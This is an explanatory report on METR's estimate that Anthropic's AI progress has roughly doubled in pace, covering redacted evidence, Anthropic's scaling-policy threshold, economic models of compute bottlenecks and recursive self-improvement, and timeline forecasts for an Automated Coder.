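AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explainer. Most of the benchmarks are internal to Anthropic. The index also includes Epoch AI's public data, but few results connect the two collections, so AECI scores are not comparable with scores on the public index.

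METR plotted the AECI scores of Anthropic's released and internal models against time and found that the slope since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier slope (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to the commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, the recent slope is about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier one was about 15.

The internal models matter a great deal to this result. A system card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models had put the acceleration at about 1.7x, and adding the latest internal models raised it to 1.9x. Mowshowitz notes that, from the public models alone, one could have argued that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

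A one-time jump in scores can look like faster progress when there are only a few models. For example, a hypothetical company's scores rise by 15 points a year, but halfway through the latest year, one unusually good model adds an extra 6 points that all later models keep. If the company finishes models at even intervals, a straight line that starts at the end of the old trend and best fits the latest year's scores rises by nearly 22 points a year, or 1.45x the old rate, even though the pace was the same before and after the jump. The difference matters for forecasting because faster progress may continue, but a one-time jump doesn't raise the later rate.

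To see how far this might explain METR's result, dprkay had Claude redraw the chart in several ways. A jump at Mythos does not fully explain the result, because later models also improved faster than the old trend. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the scores quite well. If the new slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to allow time for researchers to benefit from using it, it is 1.69 times the old one. dprkay suspects that Anthropic's pace was nearer 1.5x for much of 2026 and reached 2x only recently.

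| Analysis | Recent pace relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x–2.8x) |
| METR's alternative analysis choices | 1.1x–2.9x |
| METR's estimate with all developers' models | 1.4x |
| Anthropic's estimate, before the latest internal models | 1.7x |
| dprkay's jump at Mythos, then a new slope | 1.6x |
| dprkay's jump, with a delayed change of slope | 1.7x |

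A figure of 1.1x would mean almost no speedup, while 2.9x would mean Anthropic had made nearly three years of progress in one. The 95% interval reflects uncertainty within one method of analysis, whereas the wider range shows how much the estimate varies between methods. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment settled on about 2x, but METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3x or 3x.

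METR offered two explanations for the fall from 1.9x to 1.4x when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its later rise is only a correction and 1.4x is closer to the truth. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Their scores would then exaggerate what their models can do, and Anthropic's own trend would be more reliable. nostalgebraist's account of the industry, in which OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic only in late 2025, suggests a third explanation. OpenAI's faster progress would fall mostly within METR's earlier period, which would make the old trend steeper and the recent speedup look smaller. In that case, 1.9x could be right for Anthropic and 1.4x for the industry.

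### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR, which had seen the figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. In the formula that Ho and colleagues used, each tripling of training compute adds the same number of points, so a company that triples its compute every year gets a straight line. Growth in compute would bend that line upwards only if it sped up.

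dprkay points out that this does not necessarily rule out a jump. METR's statement concerns the rate at which compute was growing, but one model could still benefit from an unusually large training run. Mythos Preview was so much better than Claude Opus 4.7, a smaller model released soon afterwards, that dprkay finds it hard not to assume a jump. One way to reconcile this with METR's statement is that Mythos was on the long-run compute trend and the Opus models were well below it. Outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic has not published the compute used for each model.

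Hiring is another possible explanation for the apparent acceleration. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. As with compute, hiring at a steady rate would not make progress accelerate unless the new researchers were better or their number began to grow faster. METR also considered it possible that the earlier period was unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace look like an acceleration.

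METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration as of October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace is 1.9x, 80% of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7x, and everything else alone to about 1.2x. If the true acceleration is 1.4x and AI caused only half of it, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.2x.

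The best alternative explanation is still nostalgebraist's, that Anthropic was late to adopt large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI adopted it in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to have caused its fast progress, and that progress stayed fast afterwards. Anthropic's continued fast progress a year after adopting it therefore does not show that AI had become the cause.

METR had access to information that could answer this objection, including internal measurements of reinforcement learning and the compute spent on each kind of training. But Anthropic redacted its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for AI's role. At least one Anthropic researcher favoured a different explanation, which the published quotation gives only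 as a redacted "non-AI factor".

That redaction makes the 80% figure harder for outsiders to judge. A new training technique is an obvious alternative explanation for the acceleration, and a company would want to hide one from competitors. The public version may therefore make the AI explanation look stronger than it is, as well as omitting evidence for it. METR saw the evidence on both sides and still credited AI with most of the acceleration, which gives the figure some support, but its staff and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to combine the evidence.

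Public evidence about AI's contribution includes informal reports from Anthropic staff, mentioned in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), that internal models now multiply their labour by about 12. People tend to overestimate such multiples, as METR's own trial of developers showed, but even a much smaller one could noticeably speed up research. AI still helped by making people faster. METR found that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might do so soon.

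### Whether the pace could keep rising

METR found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and no strong sign of diminishing returns. This is a weaker claim than predicting that progress will accelerate. Outsiders can also learn little from it without knowing what METR examined. Possible bottlenecks include chips for experiments, the time people need to check AI's work, and a shortage of good training tasks, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of them.

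*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the acceleration as some evidence against the strictest views of the compute bottleneck, some of which Davidson has seen economists endorse. He argues that if a shortage of compute for experiments severely limited research, extra labour from AI would have made little difference. But Anthropic's pace of progress roughly doubled even though compute had not begun to grow faster.

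This argument works only if AI caused most of the acceleration. If better training methods caused it, the data are weak evidence about what extra labour can achieve without extra chips. Davidson also thinks it was always more plausible that compute would become a serious constraint later, once AI had made researchers much faster than they are now, and a doubling cannot rule that out.

### The threshold of twice as fast

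The difference between slightly less than 2x and slightly more matters in practice for Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra explains that, under the version in force since July 2026, the threshold is met if Anthropic sees or expects to see overall capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The change must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

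In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said publicly that it was below that level, and that AI had already sped up its work a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to show further improvement.

METR read a private version of the same report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that version gave a central estimate just below 2x. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR worked out from the private figures that, judging by one leading indicator, Anthropic's progress had become 1.97x as fast. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

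That criticism seems fair. Nobody can measure research speed to within 2%, so an estimate of 1.97 can't show that the true figure is below 2. Anthropic's public wording nevertheless put the estimate below that threshold, while its private wording left the question open. In its review of the February report, METR (2026) had asked for indicators that would give earlier warning than staff surveys. By August Anthropic had at least one such indicator, but the public could not see what it implied.

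METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its study of research speed. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Both can be true because a company can do research twice as fast with models that are not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

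Anthropic's public position changed during the autumn. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's study, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x. In early November, it said in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had probably already met the threshold. She works at METR but took no part in the study and saw only the public version.

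Her conclusion depends on how well METR's baseline matches the policy's. The policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR used the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic progressed faster than that average at some earlier time, it would now need a higher pace to cross the threshold. But if AI was already helping during METR's baseline period, the right baseline may be slower, which would make the threshold easier to cross.

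The requirement about AI is easier to meet because AI only has to be a plausible cause, and a guess of 80% is surely enough for that. But if the policy requires AI by itself to double the pace, METR's central figures give only 1.7x. Anthropic could also cross the threshold by expecting a doubling, without having observed one. Given METR's estimate and the lack of a clear bottleneck, it would struggle to argue that it expected to stay below 2x.

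### Benchmarks and hidden evidence

AECI measures performance on tasks with a clear definition of success. Much valuable work lacks one, including deciding which research questions are worth asking. METR is uncertain how its benchmark results relate to broader real-world ability, and Anthropic's policy concerns overall capabilities. If models improve twice as fast on clearly defined tasks but at the old rate on everything else, the threshold may still be some way off.

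Much of AI research consists of well-specified tasks, such as making code run faster or getting a training run to work. Faster progress on these could speed up development of the next generation of models even if AI's judgement improved more slowly. People would still make the most important decisions, which is consistent with METR's finding that AI cannot yet make major advances by itself.

Saturation makes the recent scores less reliable, but not obviously too high. In the formula for item response theory, a model far above a benchmark's difficulty scores nearly 100%, and so does an even better one. If a is 1, models 4 and 5 units above the benchmark's difficulty score 98.2% and 99.3%, a gap that a few faulty questions could hide. As more benchmarks become this easy, the scores of the best models depend on a handful of the hardest ones, and could be too high or too low.

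The secrecy is a harder objection to answer, because readers cannot reproduce METR's central conclusion from what Anthropic let it publish. There are still reasons to take the conclusion seriously. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. The unredacted trend in AECI points the same way as the conclusion, and METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence in its reviews of both the February and August risk reports. But the 80% figure is still METR's judgement rather than a measurement, and readers who distrust that judgement don't have the evidence to form their own.

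A fuller public version of METR's report would be useful, but Anthropic's worry about helping its competitors is reasonable, particularly if the redacted material describes better ways to train models. Other experts could examine that material in confidence. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic, and he thinks legislators should ask for the full report and whatever else the company knows.

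## From faster researchers to faster progress: the mathematics

METR's figures imply that AI by itself has made Anthropic's progress about 1.7x as fast. To interpret this, forecasters need to know how much faster researchers must work to produce that speedup, and whether the better models they build will speed up research again. Economists have simple formulas for both, but the results depend on a few parameters that nobody has measured well.

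### Combining labour with experimental compute

A laboratory finds better algorithms by having researchers design experiments and running them on its chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs with the same kind of constant-elasticity formula that Kwa used for code and other work. It can be written as:

R = [γ·K^ρ + (1 − γ)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

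R is research input, the amount of effective research the laboratory does in a given time. K is experimental compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimises costs will use about σ% more compute per researcher. Labour and compute are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, R = K^γ · L^(1−γ).

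Suppose the two inputs have equal weight (γ = ½), a laboratory cannot get more chips (K stays at 1), and AI multiplies the laboratory's research labour by 4. If σ is 1, research input rises to the square root of 4, or 2x. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and research input rises to 1 / (½ + ½ × ¼), or 1.6x.

| Labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.6x | 1.9x | 2x | 2.25x |
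| 100x | 1.98x | 6x | 10x | 30x |
| Unlimited | 2x | 32x | No ceiling | No ceiling |

Elasticities below 1 produce a ceiling because ρ is then negative. As labour grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and only the compute term remains. With σ at 0.5, this laboratory can never do more than twice its original research, however many AI researchers it employs, because they all share the same fixed supply of chips.

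The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, which corresponds to a σ of 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would then speed up software progress about 30-fold, compared with 2-fold when σ is 0.5. But at 4x labour, the speed-up is 1.9x when σ is 0.83 and 1.6x when σ is 0.5, so it is hard to tell the two values apart from measurements at today's levels of uplift.

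### Why a 1.7x gain in progress is so large

Redwood Research estimates that better algorithms account for two thirds of AI progress. If AI speeds up only this part, algorithms have to improve 2.05x as fast for overall progress to be 1.7x as fast, because 1/3 + 2/3 × 2.05 = 1.7.

Labour has to rise by more than research input does, because the supply of chips for experiments has not grown. With equal weights and σ at 1, a 2.05x increase in research input requires 4.2x as much labour, compared with 4.7x if σ is 0.83 and 3.5x if σ is 2. A labour uplift of 1.7x multiplies research input by only 1.3 and overall progress by 1.2. This is why Lifland and colleagues consider a 1.7x gain in overall progress much more important than a 1.7x gain in employees' productivity.

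With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, research input cannot exceed 2x however large the labour uplift, and that is too little to produce the 1.7x gain. METR's estimate, if correct, rules out that combination, which makes Davidson's argument about compute bottlenecks more precise. But if AI's contribution was only 1.2x, a labour uplift of 1.9x would explain it even with σ at 0.5.

In a similar calculation, Cotra estimates that a full doubling of progress would require algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens the range to 2x to 3x because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. If labour and compute matter equally, the labour uplift is the square of that, or 4x to 9x. This range includes Redwood Research's 5.3x and the figure of about 8x that Redwood attributes to the AI Futures Project's model.

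Cotra then raises her own figure to perhaps 10x, because laboratories that progress faster also use up the easier ideas faster. She compares this uplift to giving every researcher ten days for each day that passes outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people.

### The feedback loop

A second equation describes how ideas get harder to find. It comes from the economist Charles Jones, who proposed it in 1995 for technology in general:

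growth rate of A = θ · R^λ · A^(−β)

A is software efficiency, meaning how much a given stock of chips can achieve, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how growth responds to more research being done at once, and is below 1 if parallel researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth that a given amount of research produces.

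The ratio r = λ/β is the return to software research. If research grows steadily, software efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative research input. If r is 0.5, doubling efficiency takes four times as much cumulative research.

The equation also explains why Cotra raised her estimate. For growth to stay constant, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so R must grow at 1/r times the rate of A. Suppose r is 1, and a laboratory has been tripling both its software efficiency and its research input each year. For efficiency to grow twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, or 9x a year, research input must also grow 9x a year. If new staff and chips still only triple research input each year, AI's contribution must also triple every year to maintain the new pace.

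If AI does all the research, better software can increase research input automatically. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If R grows in step with A, the equation becomes:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β) = A^(β(r−1))

Growth speeds up as A rises if r is above 1. Below 1, it slows down because each improvement adds too little research to make up for the harder problems that remain. Each doubling takes 1/2^(β(r−1)) times as long as the one before. In the following table, β is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

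| Return r | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings (about 1,000x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 months | 18.2 months | 30 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 5.8 years |

With r at 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 years. In mathematical terms, an intelligence explosion means that capabilities reach infinity at a finite date. Real software would hit physical limits first, so the equation is useful only before then.

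The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion. Nine economists dispute this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), pointing out that diminishing returns or a missing input could prevent one. In the first row of the table, AI does all the research, but progress still slows.

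A return below 1 could still allow a fast transition, because automating research could suddenly speed up progress at the start. Suppose progress immediately becomes 8x as fast, so the first doubling takes six weeks instead of a year. With r at 0.7, each later doubling takes longer than the last, but software still becomes 1,000 times more efficient in less than four years, compared with ten at the old pace.

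### Estimates of the return to research

If software efficiency grows at a steady rate, r is its growth rate divided by the growth rate of research input, with both rates measured on a logarithmic scale. Both rates are hard to measure. If research input triples each year, the published estimates of algorithmic progress, which range from 2.1x to 6x a year, give an r between 0.7 and 1.6.

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that ideas were getting harder to find. In fields from farming to semiconductors, steady improvement had required more and more research. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* reports that Bloom and colleagues' estimate of r for the whole US economy was about 0.32, and that Epoch's own replication gave 0.25. At 0.32, each doubling of efficiency takes almost nine times as much research. If AI research were like the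 rest of the economy, the feedback loop would quickly fade.

Software seems to have higher returns. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied five areas of software and had its best data for the chess program Stockfish, whose developers estimate how much each update improves its playing strength. The paper converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, and measured research input by the number of tests on proposed changes. It estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is weak evidence against acceleration, because the threshold of 1 is only slightly more than one standard error above the estimate.

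The other four areas were computer vision, reinforcement learning, linear programming and programs that solve logic puzzles. The median estimate of r was above 1 in each, but not by a statistically significant margin. The researchers had only one average growth rate for each area and measured input by the number of publishing authors. The feedback loop described above also depends on reducing the compute needed to run AI researchers, whereas the vision data measure the compute needed for training and the reinforcement learning data measure how many examples a system needs.

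Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, added language models and found the same problem. Much of the probability in their estimates was above 1, but the ranges extended below it, and their measures of research input and software output were both poor.

In August 2025, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden for the research organisation Forethought, treated r as uncertain, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and a median of 1.2. Their model starts when AI can fully automate AI research. It assumes an initial speed-up of 2x to 32x, with a median of 8x, and also accounts for limits on software efficiency and diminishing returns to parallel labour. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than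 ten years' worth would. Because the range for r runs from well below the threshold to well above it, the result was almost bound to be uncertain.

### What changes when chips are fixed

The rule that progress accelerates when r is above 1 assumes that all research input grows in proportion to software efficiency. But better software increases only the labour part of that input. If the number of chips stays fixed, r has to be above a higher threshold for progress to accelerate.

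The threshold for r is 1 divided by labour's current influence on research input, which is the percentage by which research input rises when labour rises by 1%. With equal weights, this influence starts at one half, so r has to be above 2 at first. How the threshold changes after that depends on σ.

| Growth in AI labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | r above 2 | r above 2 | r above 2 | r above 2 |
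| 4x | r above 5 | r above 2.3 | r above 2 | r above 1.5 |
| 100x | r above 101 | r above 3.5 | r above 2 | r above 1.1 |

As labour becomes abundant, the requirement falls towards 1 if the inputs are substitutes but rises without limit if they are complements, in which case acceleration must eventually stop. Whitfill and Wu reach the same conclusion for the long run. They find that when the inputs are complements (σ below 1), software alone can cause an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. They consider that implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

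Their result concerns growth without limit, a stricter condition than most forecasts need. If σ is 0.83 and r is 3, progress accelerates until AI labour has grown 32-fold, then starts to slow. A society would probably regard that as an explosion, although it does not meet the stricter condition.

According to Ho and Whitfill, compute bottlenecks could cut the return to research, r, to about a third. An r of 1.5, well above the usual threshold, would become an effective 0.5.

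Two assumptions bias the calculation in the opposite direction. First, it treats better software only as a way to run more copies of the same AI researcher, but a laboratory can also use it to train a more capable one. If doubling software efficiency more than doubles the useful labour, a lower r is enough. Second, the calculation leaves out the additional chips that laboratories keep buying.

### One dataset, two elasticities

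Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing had become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two inputs are good substitutes, laboratories should have responded by using a lot more compute per employee. The economists therefore estimated:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

H is the number of employees, w is their average wage, and p is the price of compute. The estimate of σ is 2.58, which means that labour can readily replace compute.

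They then considered that experiments may need to be nearly as large as the best current models. What matters in that case is how many such experiments a laboratory can afford:

E = x · K/T

T is the compute used to train the laboratory's models, and x is how many times smaller than full size an experiment can be and still be just as informative. If a thousandth of the full size is enough, x is 1,000. When Whitfill and Wu replaced K with E in the production function, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

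The estimates differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Over the period, wages shrank as a share of research spending. In the first version, laboratories spent a larger share on compute as it became cheaper, as they would if it could substitute for researchers. In the second, they spent a larger share on frontier experiments even though these became more expensive, which suggests that laboratories could not do without them.

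The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no yearly figures for experimental compute. They assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes K/T constant, so the second version assumes that laboratories always had enough compute for the same number of frontier experiments. They acknowledge that this could make the second version badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The estimate of σ would change if the true ratio varied over time, but not if the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year.

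Whitfill and Wu report that the contrast between their low and high estimates persisted in robustness checks. The low estimate stayed near or below zero, ranging from −0.77 to 0.13. But the high estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently, which would make labour and compute slight complements. The evidence that labour can replace compute is therefore weaker than the headline figure of 2.58 suggests.

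### Compute as a brake

There is some historical evidence that a limited supply of chips would slow automated research. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have improved at similarly rapid rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try ideas that were previously too expensive. If so, past software progress depended on a growing supply of chips, and an estimate of r based on that progress would be too high for a period when the supply is fixed.

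Some algorithms may also be useless without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability and T is now training compute. If T is 10, better algorithms improve the model until A reaches 10 and C reaches 100. After that, they add nothing until the laboratory buys more chips. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp limit, but Gundlach and colleagues did find that the gains from the transformer grew with training compute.

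The main reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. Better researchers could choose experiments more carefully, find bugs before a run starts, and predict full-size results from small tests. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, this would increase x, which they treat as fixed. That is reasonable if AI is no better than people at extrapolating from small runs. If AI improved x tenfold, a laboratory would get ten times as many useful experiments from the same chips. However, the most valuable methods may look unimpressive in small experiments.

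Researchers might also look for different methods if chips were scarce. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they were planning such runs. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed hardware would have reason to look for algorithms that work well in small training runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Past dependence on scale could therefore exaggerate how much a shortage of chips would slow progress.

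A low σ may also not hold over a very wide range of inputs. The formula treats the two inputs alike, so with equal weights and σ at 0.5, a laboratory with unlimited chips and its present staff could only double its research. With a millionth of its present compute, it would do about 1/500,000 as much research as it does now, yet researchers made important discoveries in the early 2010s with a tiny fraction of today's compute. Defenders of the bottleneck can answer that ideas were easier to find then and that frontier models were small enough to test with little compute, which is the reasoning behind the version based on frontier experiments.

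Retraining adds a separate delay, because a laboratory has to train a new model before a better training method can make its AI researchers more capable. The largest training runs reportedly take three to four months. In the example with r at 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, software would need ten doublings to reach a doubling time of three months, so retraining would not be a serious constraint for years. After an initial 8x speed-up, software would double every six weeks, so retraining would be a constraint immediately.

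A laboratory can shorten its training runs if it accepts a smaller improvement in each generation of models. If its methods become four times as efficient, it can train an equally capable model in a quarter of the time, use the same time to get four times the effective compute, or halve the time and double the effective compute. Some improvements, such as software that runs existing models more cheaply, need no new pretraining run. Retraining seems more likely to slow an explosion than to prevent one.

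The supply of chips will not stay fixed for long either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows by about 3.3x a year. More capable models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. This wider feedback loop could keep progress accelerating even if software alone could not, but building data centres and power stations takes longer than changing code.

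### When AI can do only part of the research

Labour itself can be a bottleneck if AI cannot do all of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets aside experimental compute and divides research into tasks that complement one another. In this model, better technology lets a given amount of compute do more of the tasks that AI can already perform, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do.

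An extreme example shows the difference most clearly. Research consists of ten equally important tasks, none of which can substitute for another. AI does nine of them almost instantly, so all the human researchers move to the tenth and research becomes 10x as fast. Making the AI a thousand times cheaper to run then doesn't speed up research any further. If AI learns to do half of the remaining task, research becomes 20x as fast. In this example, further acceleration has to come from gains in capability rather than efficiency.

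Progress can also stall because AI improves only some of the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that needs two processes, so its total compute is the sum of what each uses. Suppose each uses half. If AI cuts the compute for one to almost nothing but cannot improve the other, total efficiency only about doubles. They call this temporary gain a growth spurt, and while it lasted it could be hard to distinguish from the beginning of an explosion.

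Agents may also use up the easier improvements. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples but reaches only the low-hanging ones. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents found cheap improvements at first, but their performance roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human researchers cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain, and their returns fell much more slowly. This suggests that running the same agents for longer is a poor substitute for better agents, at least on one small and heavily optimised problem.

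### The strength of the whole loop

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the feedback loop without choosing a value for σ. They used elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models increase research input, and more research produces better algorithms. Multiplying the strengths of these three links gives the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning one that continues without any growth in staff or chips:

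r × (effect of capability on research input) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

They set r to 1 because both algorithmic efficiency and research input had been roughly tripling each year. They used 6.5 for the effect of efficiency on capability, which means that multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The remaining link, the effect of capability on research input, must then exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point of capability must increase research input by at least 15%.

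The economists then estimated the actual increase in productivity per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI had quadrupled productivity by 2026, as Anthropic's staff survey suggested, the average increase was about 9% per point. They concluded that AI was probably not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration.

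The 9% is probably too high as an average. The survey's 4x estimate of labour uplift may be too high, and labour is only part of research. If labour and compute have equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 1, quadrupling labour only doubles research input, which lowers the 9% to about 4% per point.

But an average can hide a recent change. If the whole 4x gain had come during the last 8 of the 16 points, each of those points would have brought an increase of more than 17%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to be rising, because AI only recently became useful for research.

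The threshold is just as uncertain. One listed estimate puts algorithmic progress at 10x a year when it includes every stage of training. With research input still tripling, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7% per point, so the survey-based 9% would exceed it. Research input is also hard to measure now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

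In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a METR note about the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They do not think the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks is strong enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR's later finding at Anthropic makes a strong feedback effect more plausible, but does not establish that the effect can sustain itself, because Anthropic's staff and computing power were also growing.

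Even a self-sustaining acceleration might be narrow. It requires AI to get better only at the skills used to improve algorithms, and many of those skills involve tasks whose answers computers can check. AI could improve quickly at these tasks but slowly at work that depends on judgement or scarce data. Software research would then speed up long before the wider economy did.

Direct experiments would be more informative than further calibration from public data. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, perhaps using AI agents as the extra labour to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. With equal weights, and if progress is proportional to research input, doubling the researchers alone would give 1.33x the progress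 if σ is 0.5 and 1.41x if σ is 1. Few managers could judge such a small difference. With ten times as many researchers, the figures would be 1.8x and 3.2x, which are much easier to tell apart, but managers would have no experience of a laboratory like that.

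## How timeline models turn these estimates into dates

To produce a date, a timeline model needs a measure of today's AI, the rate at which that measure grows, and the level that counts as the milestone. The feedback equations help only with the growth rate. Forecasters have to choose the measure and the milestone level themselves, and small changes in those choices can move a date by years.

### Extrapolating coding uplift

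The simplest current model has only three inputs. Lifland and colleagues published it in August 2026 to forecast the Automated Coder (AC). They assume that coding uplift minus one grows exponentially. An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves only the gain from AI. The wait is then:

months until AC = D × log₂[(U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1)]

U_now is today's coding uplift, U_AC is the uplift that an Automated Coder (AC) would provide, and D is the number of months the gain (uplift minus 1) takes to double. Kokotajlo's median estimates were U_now = 2, U_AC = 20 and D = 5. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from August 2026, this puts the Automated Coder's arrival in May 2028.

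The same formula gives these dates when one input changes at a time.

| Uplift today | Doubling time of the gain | Uplift at AC | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | March 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 10x | December 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | September 2028 |

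Doubling or halving the starting or final uplift moves the date by one doubling time, or five months. Doubling the doubling time adds 21 months. The doubling time therefore affects the date most, but today's uplift is the hardest input to estimate. Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04x, from METR's second trial, would delay the Automated Coder until spring 2030. Anthropic's staff survey suggested 4x, which would bring it forward to September 2027. Kokotajlo chose 2x partly because Ryan Greenblatt had privately estimated a labour uplift of 1.7x for AI research as a whole, and the figure for coding alone should be higher.

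The doubling time is based on Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The gain above 1x grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, so it doubled about every two months. But the later survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, an unusually strong model for its date, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months because Lifland and Greenblatt, whose judgement he respects, thought the true figure was longer.

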